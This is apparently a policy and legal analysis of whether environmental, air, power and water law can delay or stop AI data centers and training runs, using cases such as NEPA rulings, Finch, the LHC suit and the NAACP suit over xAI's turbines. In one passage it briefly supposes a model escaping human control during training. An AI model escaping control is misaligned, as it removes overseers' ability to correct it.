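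The Espoo Convention of 1991 sets out a procedure for meeting this duty. A country planning a listed project that is likely to cause significant harm across a border must notify the affected country and give its public a chance to comment. Data centers are not on the list, but power stations with a heat output of 300 MW or more are. The countries can also agree to apply the procedure to an unlisted project. Most European states, Canada and the EU are parties. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, so only the general duty from *Pulp Mills* applies to American sites.

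A data center could plausibly meet the test if it drew its cooling water from a shared river or burned gas close to a border. Carbon emissions fit the test less easily because they cross every border but each site's share is tiny. In its non-binding 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm extends to the climate, and that assessments of individual projects should cover their climate effects. Gas plants typically emit about 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site running on gas all year would emit about 350,000 tonnes, or around 0.001% of the world's fossil-fuel emissions. The Homer City plant at full power would emit about 16 million tonnes a year, or roughly 0.04%. The court set no numerical threshold, so a state could argue that Homer City's emissions are significant, but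 it would find this much harder to argue for the 100 MW site.

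## Can an environmental case be about the danger of the AI itself?

The disputes at Faribault, Iver and Cerrillos were about air, carbon and water. Someone who worries about AI itself would also want an assessment to study what a trained model might do. Suppose the company's 100 MW site needs a federal wetlands permit, so NEPA applies, and a resident tells the agency that a model trained there could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The agency would have to consider the comment, but it almost certainly wouldn't have to study the danger.

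### Fear of an accident and the accident itself

The basic American test comes from the Supreme Court's *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), about the Three Mile Island reactor that Microsoft now wants to buy power from. The reactor was shut down for refuelling in March 1979 when the one beside it had a serious accident. A residents' association later argued that restarting the undamaged reactor would cause severe psychological harm and damage nearby communities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) declined to take evidence on this, and the Court unanimously held that NEPA didn't require it to.

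A court applying the test identifies what the federal action changes in the physical environment, then asks whether the alleged harm has a "reasonably close causal relationship" to that change. It isn't enough that the harm would not have happened without the action. The Court gave the example of federal rules so strict that hospitals close and patients die. Those deaths would not be environmental effects, however many there were, because "the gravity of harm does not change its character." This is a serious problem for safety advocates, who want a study mainly because the harm could be so severe.

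The residents lost because their harm came from fear of an accident, and a risk is not a change in the physical world. But in a footnote the U.S. Supreme Court called the effects of an actual accident "an entirely different case", and the NRC had already studied several possible accidents. So the ruling clearly excludes distress about AI, but it doesn't exclude an AI catastrophe merely because it might never happen.

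It is difficult to identify a physical change to the environment that the AI itself would cause. A reactor accident begins with radiation leaving the building that the agency licensed. If someone copies a model's parameters out of a data center, the copying doesn't change the air, land or water. Using the model for fraud or propaganda may never change them either. An engineered pathogen would, but only after someone had obtained the model, got useful help from it, made the pathogen and released it.

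The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) made this kind of argument harder still. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's environmental impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyse the extra drilling in the basin or refining on the Gulf Coast. The board estimated that the additional oil could account for 0.04 to 0.1% of global greenhouse gas emissions. An appeals court annulled the approval, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling.

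The majority held that a separate project breaks the causal chain, even if it is a foreseeable result of the project under review. It added that an agency need not study projects it has no power to regulate, and that judges should defer to any reasonable limit the agency sets on what it studies. Even a defective environmental impact statement doesn't necessarily invalidate an approval, unless there is reason to believe the agency might have refused the project if it had known more. The Court said excessive NEPA litigation had made data centers, among other things, rarer and more expensive.

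The later use of an AI model looks a lot like a separate project. Customers will run it in other buildings, perhaps years later, and the Army Corps of Engineers, which issues wetlands permits, doesn't regulate AI. A resident could reply that training is the whole reason for building the site. That is a good argument for including the training run's electricity use and heat in the assessment, but not what other people do with the model. A model that escaped human control during training would be a better example for the resident, since no outsider's choice would come between the site and the harm, but the resident would still have to point to a physical change.

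All eight participating justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor and two others gave a narrower reason. They reasoned that railway law did not let the board reject a line because of its cargo, so the board had no duty to study the oil's effects. By the same reasoning, an agency that can reject a project for more reasons has more effects to study. The Department of Energy, which offers its own land for data centers, can arguably refuse a tenant for many more reasons than the Army Corps can refuse a wetlands permit. A resident opposing a data center on the department's land at Oak Ridge would therefore have a slightly better case than one opposing the company's private site, though only three of the eight justices adopted this reasoning.

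The majority's deference also protects an agency that wants to study more than it must. A court might well tolerate a chapter on AI misuse in an environmental impact statement. If the agency then refused the permit because of that chapter, the company could sue. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that such an applicant may argue that the statute behind the permit does not allow the agency to consider the issue.

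### A different answer about oil in Surrey

A year before the Utah ruling, the UK Supreme Court reached almost the opposite result in *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). The council had approved 20 years of oil production from six wells at Horse Hill, counting only the greenhouse gases released at the site. Sarah Finch, a local resident, argued that the assessment also had to count the emissions from burning the oil, and the court agreed by three votes to two.

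The majority found that customers would inevitably burn the oil, and the council could estimate the emissions by an established method. It didn't matter that the oil would be burned elsewhere or refined first. The justices also rejected the idea that planning authorities could reasonably differ on the issue. In the United States, by contrast, the agency decides how far the review extends and the court mostly accepts its decision.

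Essex Court Chambers' *The Downstream Effects of Finch* (2025) describes immediate concern that the ruling would lead to many claims about any project with carbon-intensive downstream effects. But the New Law Journal reported that Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, limited the ruling to effects that the evidence shows are likely and that can be meaningfully assessed. The UK Supreme Court contrasted oil with steel, which has so many possible uses that a planning authority might reasonably decide it can't estimate the emissions from all of them.

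An AI model is much more like steel than oil. Its developer may not know most of its eventual uses, and nobody has an established method for estimating the expected deaths from a training run. If tests before training could reliably predict that a model of a certain size would help novices make a pathogen, the harm would be easier to assess, but it might still not be "likely". Many safety advocates want governments to act even when the probability of a catastrophe is only a few percent, and a rule about likely effects is poorly suited to such risks.

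Lord Sales, dissenting, thought it constitutionally inappropriate for a local authority to make decisions based on its own views about downstream emissions, which central government addresses through national policy. A developer could make the same objection to a county council that acts on its views about AI, and the objection would probably be stronger because councils have more experience with pollution than with AI.

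The European Union's environmental impact assessment (EIA) directive allows for unlikely events. It requires an assessment to include the expected effects of a project's "vulnerability" to major accidents or disasters. IEMA, a professional body for environmental assessors, noted the tension between this requirement and the usual focus on likely effects. The directive also lists "population and human health" among the things a project may affect. On a quick reading, these provisions seem to cover an AI catastrophe.

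But the clause concerns accidents and disasters that could strike the project and so harm the environment. The European Union's *Directive 2014/52/EU* (2014), which added the clause to the EIA directive, gives flooding, sea level rise and earthquakes as examples and refers to existing risk assessments for hazardous substances and nuclear sites. For a data center, the obvious candidates are a battery fire or a flood that washes diesel out of the backup tanks. *Annex IV* to the EIA directive, which lists what the developer's report must contain, repeats the word "vulnerability". An advocate could argue that a training run is vulnerable to sabotage or loss of control, since the directive doesn't say that an accident must involve fire or water. The Court of Justice usually reads the directive broadly, but it held in *Leth* that an assessment need cover only those effects on material assets that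 by their nature are also likely to affect the environment. A developer would ask the court to limit "human health" in the same way.

### The release of engineered bacteria

American opponents of a new technology once used NEPA to stop an experiment because of what the experiment itself might do. In 1982 two scientists at Berkeley asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for permission to spray crops with bacteria altered to stop frost forming. It would have been the first NIH-approved deliberate release of genetically engineered organisms. Three environmental groups and two individuals sued. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against the test but lifted a wider ban on approving any other release.

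The NIH's advisers at first split seven to five, then voted 19 to none for a revised plan with one site instead of six. The only sign that they had considered whether the bacteria would spread was one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. It said that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. The D.C. Circuit objected that the advisers had never considered what the surviving bacteria might do. The court also quoted a congressional report that described such releases as a "low probability, high consequence risk", and noted that Congress had named new technology as a concern when it passed NEPA.

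Some of this reasoning fits AI well. An AI company that promises its safeguards will stop nearly all misuse is making the same kind of claim the scientists made about their bacteria, and a reviewer should ask what happens in the remaining cases. The court also rejected the idea that an agency can avoid a full study by saying the effects are unknown.

The analogy fails mainly because the NIH had to approve the experiment. The university took NIH money for genetic research, had agreed to follow NIH rules and could not lawfully proceed without permission, so a court could stop the experiment under a law that binds only federal agencies. In a related ruling, a federal court held that the NIH could review private firms' proposals but didn't have to, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. A private AI company that needs no federal permission to train a model is in a similar position to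 those firms. A licensing law like the one LawAI sketches would require that permission. A federal agency that trained a model on its own supercomputers would also be fairly close to the NIH case.

The other difference is that bacteria blown off a potato field physically enter the environment, where they may multiply, so the plaintiffs did not need a long account of what other people would do with them.

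The precedent is also weaker now. The court relied partly on a White House regulation, since rescinded, that made unknown risks a reason for fuller study. The court also treated the lack of a proper assessment as an irreparable injury in itself. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), a case about genetically engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court rejected the presumption that a NEPA violation normally justifies an injunction. A plaintiff seeking one must now show that irreparable harm is likely.

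Even so, the delay was long. The university had planned its test for May 1984, but *Deliberate Release* (1988) dates the first approved field test of altered bacteria to 1987. The lawsuit was only one cause. By 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency was issuing permits for such tests under pesticide law, and a court upheld one of the permits (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986). County supervisors in Monterey, California, imposed a moratorium on another test, forcing it to move.

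### The collider and the end of the world

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. They alleged that its collisions might create a microscopic black hole, or start a runaway reaction that would convert the Earth into exotic matter. They argued that the US government had violated NEPA by helping to build the machine without an environmental impact statement. This is the NEPA suit most similar to a case about existential risk from AI, and the plaintiffs lost both in the district court and on appeal.

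In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii focused on whether U.S. involvement in the Large Hadron Collider was a major federal action. Two federal agencies had given $531 million, about 9% of the estimated cost, and the United States had a non-voting observer seat on the council of CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider. The court dismissed the case without deciding whether the collider was safe.

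The appeal failed on a different ground, standing. A plaintiff in federal court must show an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), the Ninth Circuit found that Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, not a "credible threat of harm". He also failed to show causation or a possible remedy, because CERN controlled the collider and was not a party to the case. The decision is unpublished and sets no precedent, but its reasoning is conventional and another court would probably follow it.

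Someone suing over AI would have better evidence of danger than the plaintiffs in the CERN case. CERN's safety reviewers had found no basis for concern about the collisions, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A judge would find it harder to dismiss a danger that the developers take seriously. Most of the developers are also American companies, which an American court can order to stop if a law gives it grounds.

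It would still be hard to show a sufficiently definite injury. Courts sometimes accept a small probability of harm if the plaintiff can calculate it. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge exemptions for an ozone-destroying pesticide because an expert estimated that two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members would develop skin cancer as a result. No comparable calculation exists for AI. Two rulings from June 2026 suggest that judges remain strict. In *Clean Air Council v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California found that environmental groups worried about hydrogen fluoride at oil refineries had not alleged a "credible threat" that the harm would materialise, though it let them amend their complaint. The same month, the Ninth Circuit found the injuries of young people suing over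 fossil fuel policy too speculative, according to Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Lack Of Standing In Youths’ Climate Change Suit* (2026). A court that considers the link between fuel policy and climate injury too speculative is unlikely to accept that a wetlands permit could lead to human extinction.

### Attackers at nuclear sites

Harm from AI misuse depends on someone deliberately committing a crime, a problem that the bacteria and the collider did not raise. Two federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether NEPA covers such crimes at nuclear sites.

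*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006) concerned a proposed storage facility for spent fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The NRC refused as a matter of policy to consider a terrorist attack in its environmental review. It argued that an attack was too remote from its licensing decision and that it couldn't calculate the probability of one. The Ninth Circuit found the refusal unreasonable, partly because the NRC was putting great effort into defending nuclear sites against such attacks. The court read *Metropolitan Edison* as a ruling about how closely a harm must follow from a physical change. An attack that released radiation would obviously change the environment, so the court asked only whether the attack was too remote and speculative to consider.

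Three years later, in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. NRC*, the Third Circuit disagreed. New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek reactor before renewing its license. The court compared the renewal to a defendant's act in an ordinary injury case, where a third party's crime can break the chain of causation. It added that the NRC does not control airspace, and that the agency had already studied severe accidents and concluded that the damage from an attack would be no worse.

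A claim about terrorists using an AI model would fail immediately under the Third Circuit's approach but would have a better chance under the Ninth Circuit's. If the government itself had warned that foreign spies were trying to steal a company's models, an agency could hardly call theft too speculative to consider. But the attack considered at Diablo Canyon would have released radiation from the licensed site, while copying a model would release nothing, and any damage would depend on further crimes elsewhere. *Seven County* probably also weakened the Ninth Circuit's ruling, since it requires judges to defer to agencies on how far to follow a causal chain.

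Neither ruling binds the federal courts in Texas, Tennessee or Indiana, where the Abilene, Memphis and New Carlisle campuses stand. The California victory also did little to change the project. The NRC wrote a supplementary assessment, found that an attack would have no significant environmental impact, and won when the same group sued again. Even if a court ordered an agency to study AI misuse, the agency could also write an assessment that found no significant impact.

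### Does it matter why someone sues?

A resident who cannot raise the danger of AI in court may still be able to sue over another harm. Suppose the company's turbines keep her awake, and the agency's noise study contains an obvious mistake. She cares about the noise, but she would not have hired a lawyer if the site had been a warehouse instead of an AI data center. American courts would generally let her sue.

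Noise gives a neighbour standing because it is a real injury that a court can reduce. She must also pass the zone-of-interests test, which asks whether the interest she wants to protect is arguably among those the statute protects or regulates. Under NEPA, that interest must be environmental, so a rival company that only wanted to avoid competition would fail. A neighbour who wants to sleep would pass even if she has a deeper reason for objecting to the project, because the test concerns the injury she alleges.

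In the *Monsanto* alfalfa case, conventional farmers feared that genes from the engineered crop would spread into their own, which was an environmental harm, but they also feared losing customers. The Supreme Court held that their wish to avoid economic loss did not disqualify them. In an older case, *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Court went further and let plaintiffs use one injury to establish standing while suing over a different grievance. People who lived near planned nuclear plants challenged a law that capped the industry's liability for a catastrophe. No catastrophe had happened, so their standing rested on more ordinary effects, such as the warming of two nearby lakes. They lost on the merits, but the Court let them argue the case. Their claim was constitutional, however, and a plaintiff who sues under NEPA still has to stay within NEPA's subject matter.

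Within that subject matter, she can use one injury to challenge an unrelated flaw. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Jewell* (2013), the D.C. Circuit allowed people harmed by local pollution from coal mining to challenge the government's analysis of climate change, because annulling the coal leases would remedy their local injury whichever flaw the court found. If a court ever accepted that harm from a trained model was an environmental effect, the resident's injury from the noise would allow her to raise it. She would not have to prove, as Wagner did, that the end of the world threatened her personally, but she would still have to meet the causal test, so the case would almost certainly remain about noise.

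An AI safety organisation is in a weaker position to sue than a neighbour. To have standing, a group normally needs a member with an injury, not just concern about the issue, and the lawsuit must relate to the group's purpose. Turbine noise has little to do with preventing an AI catastrophe, although courts apply this requirement fairly leniently. Under the European Union's EIA directive, organisations that promote environmental protection and meet national requirements automatically count as having an interest in the procedure, while AI groups and others have to show one. So the natural plaintiff is a neighbour or an established environmental group, and a safety organisation would do better to support one of them than to sue in its own name.

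Motive can still matter. US federal rules forbid filing a suit for an improper purpose such as harassment or needless delay, so a plaintiff who wrote that she was suing only to delay the company by six months would be taking a risk, especially if her legal arguments were weak. In England, the Court of Appeal said in *Feakins* (2003) that a claimant without a sufficient private interest might lose standing by acting out of ill will or for another improper purpose. A resident beside the turbines has a private interest, so the English warning mainly concerns outsiders.

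In *Seven County*, the majority remarked with clear disapproval that opponents who use NEPA may not always be "entirely motivated by concern for the environment." Its solution was to make judges defer to agencies, not to have them investigate why people sue. That makes NEPA suits harder to win for everyone, including sincere environmentalists.

### Immigration and the Everglades

Opponents of immigration have used an environmental suit to pursue another political aim. In *Whitewater Draw Natural Resource Conservation District v. Mayorkas* (2021), ranchers, conservation districts and groups that wanted less immigration argued that the government should have assessed the environmental effects of several immigration programs. They said that immigration increased population, development and emissions. The Ninth Circuit did not object to the plaintiffs' politics, but it rejected the case because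 the alleged harm depended on too many guesses about why individual migrants would decide to come.

The Massachusetts Coalition for Immigration Reform and other plaintiffs did better with a narrower suit, which challenged President Biden's decisions to stop building the border wall and to end a program that made asylum seekers wait in Mexico. After a trial, a federal judge in Washington ruled in September 2024 that the government had violated NEPA by making those decisions without environmental review. An Arizona rancher had standing because he could show that increased border crossings had damaged his land. The ruling came before *Seven County*, and an appeals court might now say that the government's decisions did not legally cause the damage because thousands of migrants made their own choices. But the ruling shows that a judge will hear a political opponent who has suffered real environmental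 damage.

People on the other side of the immigration debate have also used NEPA. In June 2025 Florida began turning an airfield in the Everglades into an immigration detention center, which officials called "Alligator Alcatraz". Friends of the Everglades and the Center for Biological Diversity sued, and the Miccosukee Tribe joined them. Many people who supported the suit were angrier about the detention than about the wetlands. But the plaintiffs' own environmental interest was hard to doubt, since Friends of the Everglades began in 1969 as a campaign against a giant airport at the same site.

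In August 2025, a federal judge ordered the center to stop accepting new detainees and to remove its generators and lighting within 60 days. Two weeks later, the Eleventh Circuit suspended the order by two votes to one, and the center stayed open while the appeal continued. The majority thought NEPA probably didn't apply, because Florida had built the center and had not yet received any federal money for it. About a month later, the federal government approved roughly $608 million in funding.

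The company could copy Florida's timing by building its data center with private money and applying for a federal loan only after the servers were running. It could then argue that there had been no federal action to assess when construction began.

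## What can air, power and water permits stop?

A data center must comply with its permits for as long as it operates, so a violation can interrupt a training run that has already begun. In the United States, the air permit is the most powerful of these, but it matters mainly when a company generates its own electricity. A site that buys all its power from the grid emits very little except when it tests or uses its backup generators.

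### How air permits work

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national limits on the concentration of common pollutants in the air. Each state writes a plan for meeting them, and once EPA approves the plan, federal courts can enforce it. NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which began the group's lawsuit against xAI, sets out how the rules apply to a new gas-fired plant in an area that officially meets those limits:

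1. **Size.** A plant is a major source if it could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year. This potential normally assumes that every turbine runs at full power all year, unless a binding limit prevents it.
2. **Review before construction.** The company needs a permit before it builds a major source. It has to show by modelling that the plant won't push pollution above the national limits, and the public can comment. Smaller plants usually need a simpler state permit.
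3. **Best available control technology.** The permitting authority works out the largest reduction in emissions that the plant can achieve, taking cost and energy use into account, and makes it a binding limit.
4. **Operation.** The company needs an operating permit and must stay within its limits continuously.

Hazardous pollutants have a lower threshold. A plant that could emit 10 tons of formaldehyde a year, for example, is a major source of hazardous pollution.

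A data center's emissions depend as much on the kind of turbine as on the size of the site. The NAACP estimates that the 27 turbines in its complaint, which can generate 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. At that rate, 3.4 tons per megawatt, a plant reaches the 250-ton threshold for a major source at about 73 MW. The company's 100 MW site could emit about 340 tons, so it would be a major source. But Mississippi has approved a cleaner 1,200 MW plant for xAI on the same land, with a limit of 423 tons a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. With turbines that clean, the 100 MW site could do the same computing and emit only 35 tons.

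The company could also keep the dirtier turbines and accept a binding limit on their hours. At full power, they would take about 266 days to emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides, long enough for two 100-day training runs. The limit would let the site avoid major-source review for nitrogen oxides, although it would probably still need the simpler state permit.

Backup generators are much less useful for training. Federal rules let emergency engines run for as long as an emergency lasts, but generally allow only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, equal to about four days of training.

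A court can impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation and order the company to stop. One violation lasting 100 days could cost up to $12.4 million. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $138 million, so a company in a hurry might accept the penalty. The maximum would rise to $336 million if a court counted each of 27 turbines as a separate violation. An injunction is still the greater threat, because it can cut off the power before the run is finished.

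### The turbines at Southaven

xAI's earlier dispute over Colossus 1 in Memphis shows how slow the permit process can be compared with training. By March 2025, the complaint alleges, the site had 35 turbines without permits. The company eventually got a permit for a different set of turbines, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The county issued it in July 2025, the same month that xAI released Grok 4, which it had trained at the site.

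For Colossus 2, xAI put its power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, about a mile from the data center and across the state line. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that it needed no permit for the turbines, and the first three arrived within days. The regulator considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and temporary because each would remain for less than 12 months.

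The NAACP challenged this through a citizen suit, in which a private party sues an alleged violator to enforce an environmental statute. For most violations, the plaintiff must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. The NAACP sent its notice on February 13, 2026, and sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech 60 days later.

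The complaint alleges that the companies built and ran the plant without the required state permits, built a major source of air pollution without the required federal review and best available controls, and broke the rules on hazardous pollutants. The NAACP wants the turbines shut off until the companies get permits. It also wants pollution controls and penalties.

In its complaint, the NAACP answers the "mobile source" defense by pointing out that EPA's turbine standards treat a turbine as stationary if it doesn't propel itself and nobody intends to move it while it runs, even if it is mounted on a vehicle. At Southaven the turbines sit on concrete pads, and some have exhaust stacks as tall as a three-storey building. The NAACP also argues that Mississippi's plan has no exemption for temporary plants.

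xAI disputes the harm as well as the law. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), the company relies on the state's written approval, the area's official status as meeting federal air standards, and modelling that it says shows no violations. The NAACP alleges that recent monitoring shows ozone above the federal standard. Both could be right about the area's status, because an official designation can lag behind the measurements.

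On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would turn the turbines off while the case continues. In *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*, Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, accuses xAI of adding turbines instead of dealing with the violations. Lin (2026) reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* that the plant had 69 turbines by October. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about three times the estimate in the complaint.

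### The government's reasons for ending the case

In *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on June 15, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. To justify this, it cited the president's policy of American dominance in AI and called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". In a declaration, the military's chief AI officer credited Grok with helping American forces fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The officer warned that an energy shortage could stop the military from using, refining and upgrading the model.

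Arnold & Porter noted that the department did not address the merits of the NAACP's claims. The department also argued that the judge had no power to review its reasons. It said the Clean Air Act gives the government the main role in enforcement, so the government's right to join a citizen suit includes the right to end it. It added that the Constitution gives the power to enforce federal law to the executive branch, not to private groups.

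In this case, the government openly used its aim for AI to try to end an environmental case. People usually worry instead that an official will use environmental law to pursue an unstated aim about AI. If appeal courts accept the department's theory, an AI company's neighbours could sue over its turbines only while the government allowed it, whatever the turbines emitted.

### What the judge has decided

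On October 19, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the government could join the case but that the Clean Air Act did not let it dismiss the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Lin quotes her view that Congress meant to let people sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act "for whatever reason".

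Four days later the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection. According to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), the claim relies on much the same reading of the Act and the Constitution.

On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she held that the Act allowed the NAACP to sue and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan. She also held that citizen suits are constitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs sue on their own behalf and don't exercise the government's power. Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026) adds that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court.

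These rulings badly weaken xAI's main defense, but Brown has not decided whether the company broke the law or how much the turbines pollute. She also had not announced a decision on the injunction by November 22, judging by the case updates in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities*. That date was 200 days after the NAACP's request, long enough for two 100-day training runs.

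An appeal could still change the result. The government had already appealed to the Fifth Circuit in September, arguing that Brown's delay amounted to a refusal. Brown called that appeal premature, and the Fifth Circuit declined to pause her case. But *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, notes that several Fifth Circuit judges raised related concerns about citizen suits when dissenting in an earlier case against ExxonMobil. So the government's theory has a better chance there than its loss before Brown suggests.

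National security could matter again when Brown considers the injunction, because judges weigh the public interest and the harm to each side before granting one. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training exercises, holding that the Navy's needs plainly outweighed the possible harm to whales. Brown could find that xAI probably broke the law and still let the turbines run, perhaps with tighter pollution controls or a deadline.

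xAI told the Fifth Circuit that with an injunction in place, "the Grok tool would effectively cease to function". It added that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A company opposing an injunction has every reason to stress the damage, but if this is roughly correct, an order about one company's turbines could disrupt the models of three developers. It would not necessarily stop training, since the companies would decide how to use whatever power remained.

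The effect would also shrink as xAI replaced the turbines. The company said in October that it had removed nearly a dozen and was moving to permanent, permitted power. Because the permanent plant was delayed, the state let some temporary turbines run for five more months. The NAACP and two other groups have separately appealed against the permit for the permanent plant's 41 turbines, so xAI's replacement supply isn't entirely secure. But if xAI wins that appeal, it can train with more than twice the 495 MW in the original complaint without breaking any air law.

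### EPA's changes in 2026

EPA has been making air permits easier to get or unnecessary. Arnold & Porter lists several of these changes, and Bloomberg Law's *EPA Seeks to Loosen Air Permitting to Speed Up Data Centers* (2026) describes the ones from May.

| Change | Status |
|---|---|
| Weaker emission standards for smaller "temporary" turbines, and a conditional exclusion for turbines that count as mobile sources | Final rule, January 2026 |
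| Companies may build parts that emit nothing, such as concrete pads and some buildings, before they get a major-source permit | Proposed in May 2026, with a 45-day comment period |
| EPA can review an operating permit at the same time as the public, not afterwards | Guidance, May 2026 |
| No public notice for construction permits for smaller sources | Proposed in July 2026 |
| Off-grid plants that serve data centers fall outside the federal acid rain program | Guidance, July 2026 |

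A turbine can use the January rule's exclusion only if it qualifies as a mobile source, so the rule doesn't necessarily exempt xAI's turbines. Earthjustice says EPA ruled that turbines like xAI's need permits. Weaker emission standards don't remove the need for a permit either, because the two requirements are separate.

The change to construction rules could matter more for future sites. A company now breaks the law if it pours its turbine foundations before it has a permit, which gives the permitting authority some control over the timetable. Under the proposal, the company could finish the foundations and buildings before the authority decides on the turbines. It would risk a denial, but officials might find it harder to deny a permit for a nearly complete project.

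### Power from the grid

A company can avoid most of these air rules by connecting to the grid, but then it depends on the utility and the grid operator. Texas's S.B. No. 6 governs how large sites connect and what happens in an emergency. A company whose site reaches the law's 75 MW threshold must pay for a study and disclose whether it is seeking a similar connection elsewhere in the state. This helps the grid operator tell real projects from speculative ones.

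Large sites that connect after 2025 must also have equipment that lets the utility cut their power when an electricity shortage forces controlled blackouts. The grid operator can tell sites with enough backup generation to run their generators or reduce their demand. Some critical industrial users are exempt.

These emergency powers can stop a training run, but only briefly. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training and can resume from the latest one. A ten-hour interruption would delay a 100-day run by about 0.4%, plus the time needed to restart. Texas could not use these powers to end a run, because they depend on an emergency that normally lasts hours or days.

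A connection policy can restrict construction for much longer, as it has in Ireland. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had accepted almost no new ones around Dublin for several years. Under a new policy the energy regulator adopted in December 2025, a new data center must provide generation or storage, on its site or nearby, to match the demand it wants to connect, and make that capacity available to the electricity market. After a transition of up to six years, it must also meet 80% of its annual demand from additional Irish renewable sources.

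The 100 MW site would therefore need about 100 MW of its own generation or storage, even with a grid connection. That makes building in Ireland slower and more expensive, but a developer can still train its model in another country or put more efficient chips into an existing Irish data center.

The obvious way to avoid both policies is to leave the grid, but in the United States, a company that replaces grid power with gas turbines becomes subject to the air rules again, which is how xAI ended up in court. Several footprint laws together are harder to avoid than any one alone. But separate agencies apply these laws, and one agency decided that xAI did not need a permit.

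### Water in Oregon and Arizona

A data center may need separate permission to take water for cooling and to discharge it. Arnold & Porter finds that most lawsuits have concerned pollution, although the public is mostly angry about water consumption.

Residents of eastern Oregon sued Amazon over nitrates in their drinking water. Evaporative cooling leaves nitrates behind, so a data center that uses nitrate-rich groundwater discharges water with a higher concentration of nitrate. The residents alleged that this wastewater had added to the contamination of their wells. In June 2026 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a proposed settlement, reportedly worth $20.5 million, that would improve residents' access to clean water but would not limit what Amazon did with its servers.

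The discharge permit in that dispute belonged to the Port of Morrow, which takes wastewater from data centers and food processors and spreads it on farmland. State regulators fined the port in 2022 for spreading too much nitrogen and tightened its permit to restrict spreading in winter, when crops can't absorb it. In January 2025 the port was running out of storage, and its customers risked having to shut down. Governor Tina Kotek declared an emergency and relaxed the restriction for about six weeks. The permit could have stopped a data center, so the state didn't fully enforce it.

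In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, denied city water to Project Blue, a large planned data-center campus, by voting unanimously against annexing its site. The developer switched to a design that needs almost no water for cooling and continued outside the city limits. As with Google in Chile, the opponents saved a lot of water, but anyone hoping to prevent AI training there would have gained only a delay and perhaps a higher electricity bill for the developer.

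### Could a permit single out training?

A regulator probably could not use an ordinary air or water permit to forbid training while allowing other computing. The Clean Air Act requires a public hearing on a major new source of air pollution, where people can raise alternatives and "other appropriate considerations", so a resident could talk about dangerous AI. But an authority that wrote "no training" into the permit would have to explain how the ban would help air quality.

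The same problem affects connection agreements and water permits. A company could voluntarily accept a limit on training in exchange for a quicker connection, but enforcing that bargain would require some way to check what the chips were doing.

Electricity regulators have one legitimate technical reason to treat training differently from other computing. During a large run, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause together to exchange results. Engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia reported in 2025 that this makes a site's power demand swing sharply and repeatedly, which can damage grid equipment. Ordinary cloud computing is much steadier because its many users don't all pause at once. A grid operator could therefore limit rapid swings, and the limit would fall mainly on training.

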